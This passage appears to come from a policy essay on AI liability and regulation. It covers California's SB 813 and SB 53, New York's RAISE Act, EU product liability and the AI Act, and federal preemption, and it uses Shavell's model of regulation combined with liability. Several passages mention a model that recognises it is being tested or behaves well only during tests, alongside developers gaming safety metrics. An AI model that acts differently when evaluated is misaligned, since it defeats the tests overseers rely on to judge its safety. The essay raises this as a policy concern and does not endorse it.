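The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), explains the first retreat. Once a developer had its certificate, it would have had little economic reason to keep looking for new risks. The committee called this a "check-the-box" approach and warned that it would set a ceiling on safety instead of a floor. Companies that used a certified model would also have had reason not to examine it, because knowing about a fault could turn an innocent mistake into intentional misconduct.

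The certifying organisations would have had weak incentives too, because they would have competed for developers' business and the only penalty for misconduct was losing their status. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that a good certificate needed no special protection because courts could already take it into account. Business groups opposed the bill as well. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear, and TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the state to build on established standards bodies' work.

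The second version, described in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), replaced the defence with a presumption. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), has neither. It gives an audit about the same weight a court would probably have given it anyway, and provides that failing to meet one of the law's standards does not in itself make a company liable.

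According to Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the law takes effect on 1 January. The scheme is voluntary, and the state has until January 2028 to set the rules for choosing auditors. A developer may pay its auditor, but the payment must not depend on the result. This removes the most obvious incentive for auditors to be lenient, though a developer unhappy with its result could still hire a different auditor the following year.

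A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025*, would give some AI developers immunity from civil suits. According to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, the immunity would cover a model's errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors or engineers, use it in their work. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill in June 2025, and PolicySoup lists it as still in committee.

Senator Cynthia Lummis says in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that her bill does not create blanket immunity, since developers would have to publish information about their models and professionals would remain responsible for checking the output. A patient could still sue the doctor. But a doctor cannot retrain a faulty model, and could not pay for a fault that injured thousands of other doctors' patients. The bill requires disclosure rather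 than a safe result, so a developer might also qualify for immunity by publishing a gamed score.

### A lower floor with liability above it

Regulation and liability can each make up for a weakness in the other. A regulatory standard requires a minimum level of care even from firms that could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Liability encourages more care from firms that know they are more dangerous than the regulator realises.

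Shavell's 1983 model also shows how high the floor should be. In a numerical example, firms could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the regulator cannot tell which firms are the dangerous ones. If a firm spends $x$ dollars on care, the probability of an accident is

$$p(x) = e^{-0.1x}$$

With regulation alone, the best standard makes every firm spend $86.12, the right amount for a firm that could cause the average harm of $55,000. With liability as well, the best standard depends on how much firms can pay and how likely victims are to sue:

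| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Best standard | Firms that spend more than the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could cause more than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could cause more than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | None |

Without liability, lowering the standard makes every firm less careful. Liability limits this effect to the least dangerous firms, because it leads the others to spend more than the standard requires. The regulator can then lower the standard to spare low-risk firms some needless expense. In the last row, liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard, so the regulator gains nothing by lowering it.

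A complete compliance defence would undo this result. If meeting the $70 standard ended a firm's liability, no firm would spend more than $70, however dangerous it was. The regulator would have to raise the standard back to $86.12. Developers that ask for a safe harbour should therefore expect stricter rules in exchange.

In Shavell's model, the regulator can see how much care each firm takes. When a regulator relies instead on a metric that firms can game, a lower minimum standard has another advantage. Even a fully liable developer may be tempted to fake required checks that go beyond the safety work it already wants to do.

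The argument for a lower floor is much weaker for catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer. The regulator may also know about dangers that developers underestimate. When Shavell added a danger that only the regulator could see, the best regulatory standard to combine with liability rose from $70 to $81 if the danger was larger than firms expected. A sensible AI regulator might therefore relax its tests for harms that developers can pay for, but keep demanding tests for pandemics and loss of control.

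### State laws on frontier AI in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and which results it would treat as a catastrophic risk. Developers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state sets no required test results, so each developer largely chooses its own surrogate metrics.

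The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that this cap applies even to major incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They quote the law's author, Scott Wiener, as saying that SB 53 focuses on transparency, whereas SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, focused more on liability. Schwarcz and Wolff support the change because incident reports would give regulators and insurers data they now lack.

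New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the news site The Paypers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit could expose a carelessly run test if the auditor checked more than whether the company had followed its own procedures.

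Fines of this size would not deter the developer in the running example. Gaming the metrics saves it $90 million, so California would have to prove 90 separate violations to cancel the saving, even if it were certain to catch every one. New York, where fines are higher, would have to prove 30. If the developer had only a one in ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $900 million to deter it.

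Victims cannot sue a developer merely for breaking the reporting rules in the California or New York law, but they can still bring ordinary negligence or product liability claims. Developers' published frameworks may help them. If a developer promised to delay any model that reached a certain score, then released one anyway, a jury could compare the promise with what the company did.

### European law

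The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries caused by defective products, and explicitly covers software and AI systems. Member states can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical products with the same defect, which the old directive allowed.

Passing a safety test does not protect a manufacturer from liability under the directive. The court considers compliance with a mandatory safety rule along with the other evidence, but it presumes a defect if the product breaks a rule designed to prevent the injury in question. It can also presume a defect when the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

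Two limits matter for AI disasters. Only individuals can claim, so a power company could not recover its losses after a cyberattack, and individuals cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work. Manufacturers can usually escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer whose model behaved well only during tests might argue that no existing method could have exposed the defect.

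Since the EU abandoned its AI Liability Directive, negligence claims over AI remain subject to each country's own rules.

The EU's fines are much larger than the American ones. Under the AI Act, a company that makes general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $30 billion of revenue, the maximum is $900 million. A one in ten chance of paying that would cancel the $90 million saving from gaming the metrics, although regulators do not always impose the maximum.

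### Would federal law override the states?

Congress has not yet barred states from regulating frontier AI, but legislators have drafted two proposals that would. One is a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

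Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone, so it would probably survive that wording. A law such as the ARCH Act, which would make only frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, might not. Developers could also argue, as Medtronic did about its catheter, that a verdict about how they trained a model is a state requirement. Congress could prevent this dispute by stating that the bill preserves injury claims.

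Senate negotiators are working on a broader bill but had published no text by mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. If the final bill created a duty of care that victims could not enforce in court, a developer that got a dangerous model past the government's tests might face no liability.

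A power to block models is also different from approval, because an agency that declines to block a release may have examined the model very little. Shielding the developer from liability on that basis would be harder to justify than the bar on claims in *Riegel*, where the FDA had reviewed the device in detail.

### Using lawsuits to correct a metric

An accident involving a model that passed its tests suggests that the tests may be flawed, but a regulator may not know how. A lawsuit can help identify the flaw, because the victims' lawyers can use the company's records to compare the model's behaviour in the accident with its behaviour during testing. They may find that the developer gamed the test, that the model recognised that it was being tested, or that the test never covered the danger.

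The trial record in Levine's case, for example, showed at least 20 earlier Phenergan injections that had led to gangrene and an amputation. In upholding the verdict, the Supreme Court noted that lawsuits can uncover dangers missed by the FDA, which had limited staff to monitor about 11,000 drugs. Six months later, the FDA required its strongest type of warning on injections of the drug. The lawsuit may not have been the reason, but the approved label had clearly needed correction.

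The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would make such evidence easier to obtain for AI. Under the bill, complying with regulations "does not by itself defeat liability". A court deciding whether a model was defective would consider how independent and thorough the testing was, and whether the developer had tried its controls under realistic conditions rather than only in a laboratory.

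The bill would also require developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If a developer could not produce them, the court could assume that the missing records would have hurt its case. That would discourage developers from keeping little evidence to avoid liability, and would preserve the records a regulator needs to fix a test.

A regulator could respond to a lawsuit by adding the conditions that led to the accident, retesting other companies' models, or investigating the auditor. SB 813 requires California to regularly review its criteria for auditors and to consider suspending an auditor whose conduct raises doubts about its competence. An earlier version would also have let the attorney general remove a certifier after a model it had approved caused significant harm, but the final law does not list that as a ground.

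Lawsuits will correct some kinds of metrics better than others. They reveal most about harms that victims notice and can trace, so a regulator that relied on them too heavily might improve its tests for bad medical advice while learning little about loss of control. A case may also take years, by which time the developer has replaced the model. A confidential settlement can keep the evidence from the regulator, but a law could require the parties to hand over any evidence about failed safety tests as soon as they find it, even if they later settle.
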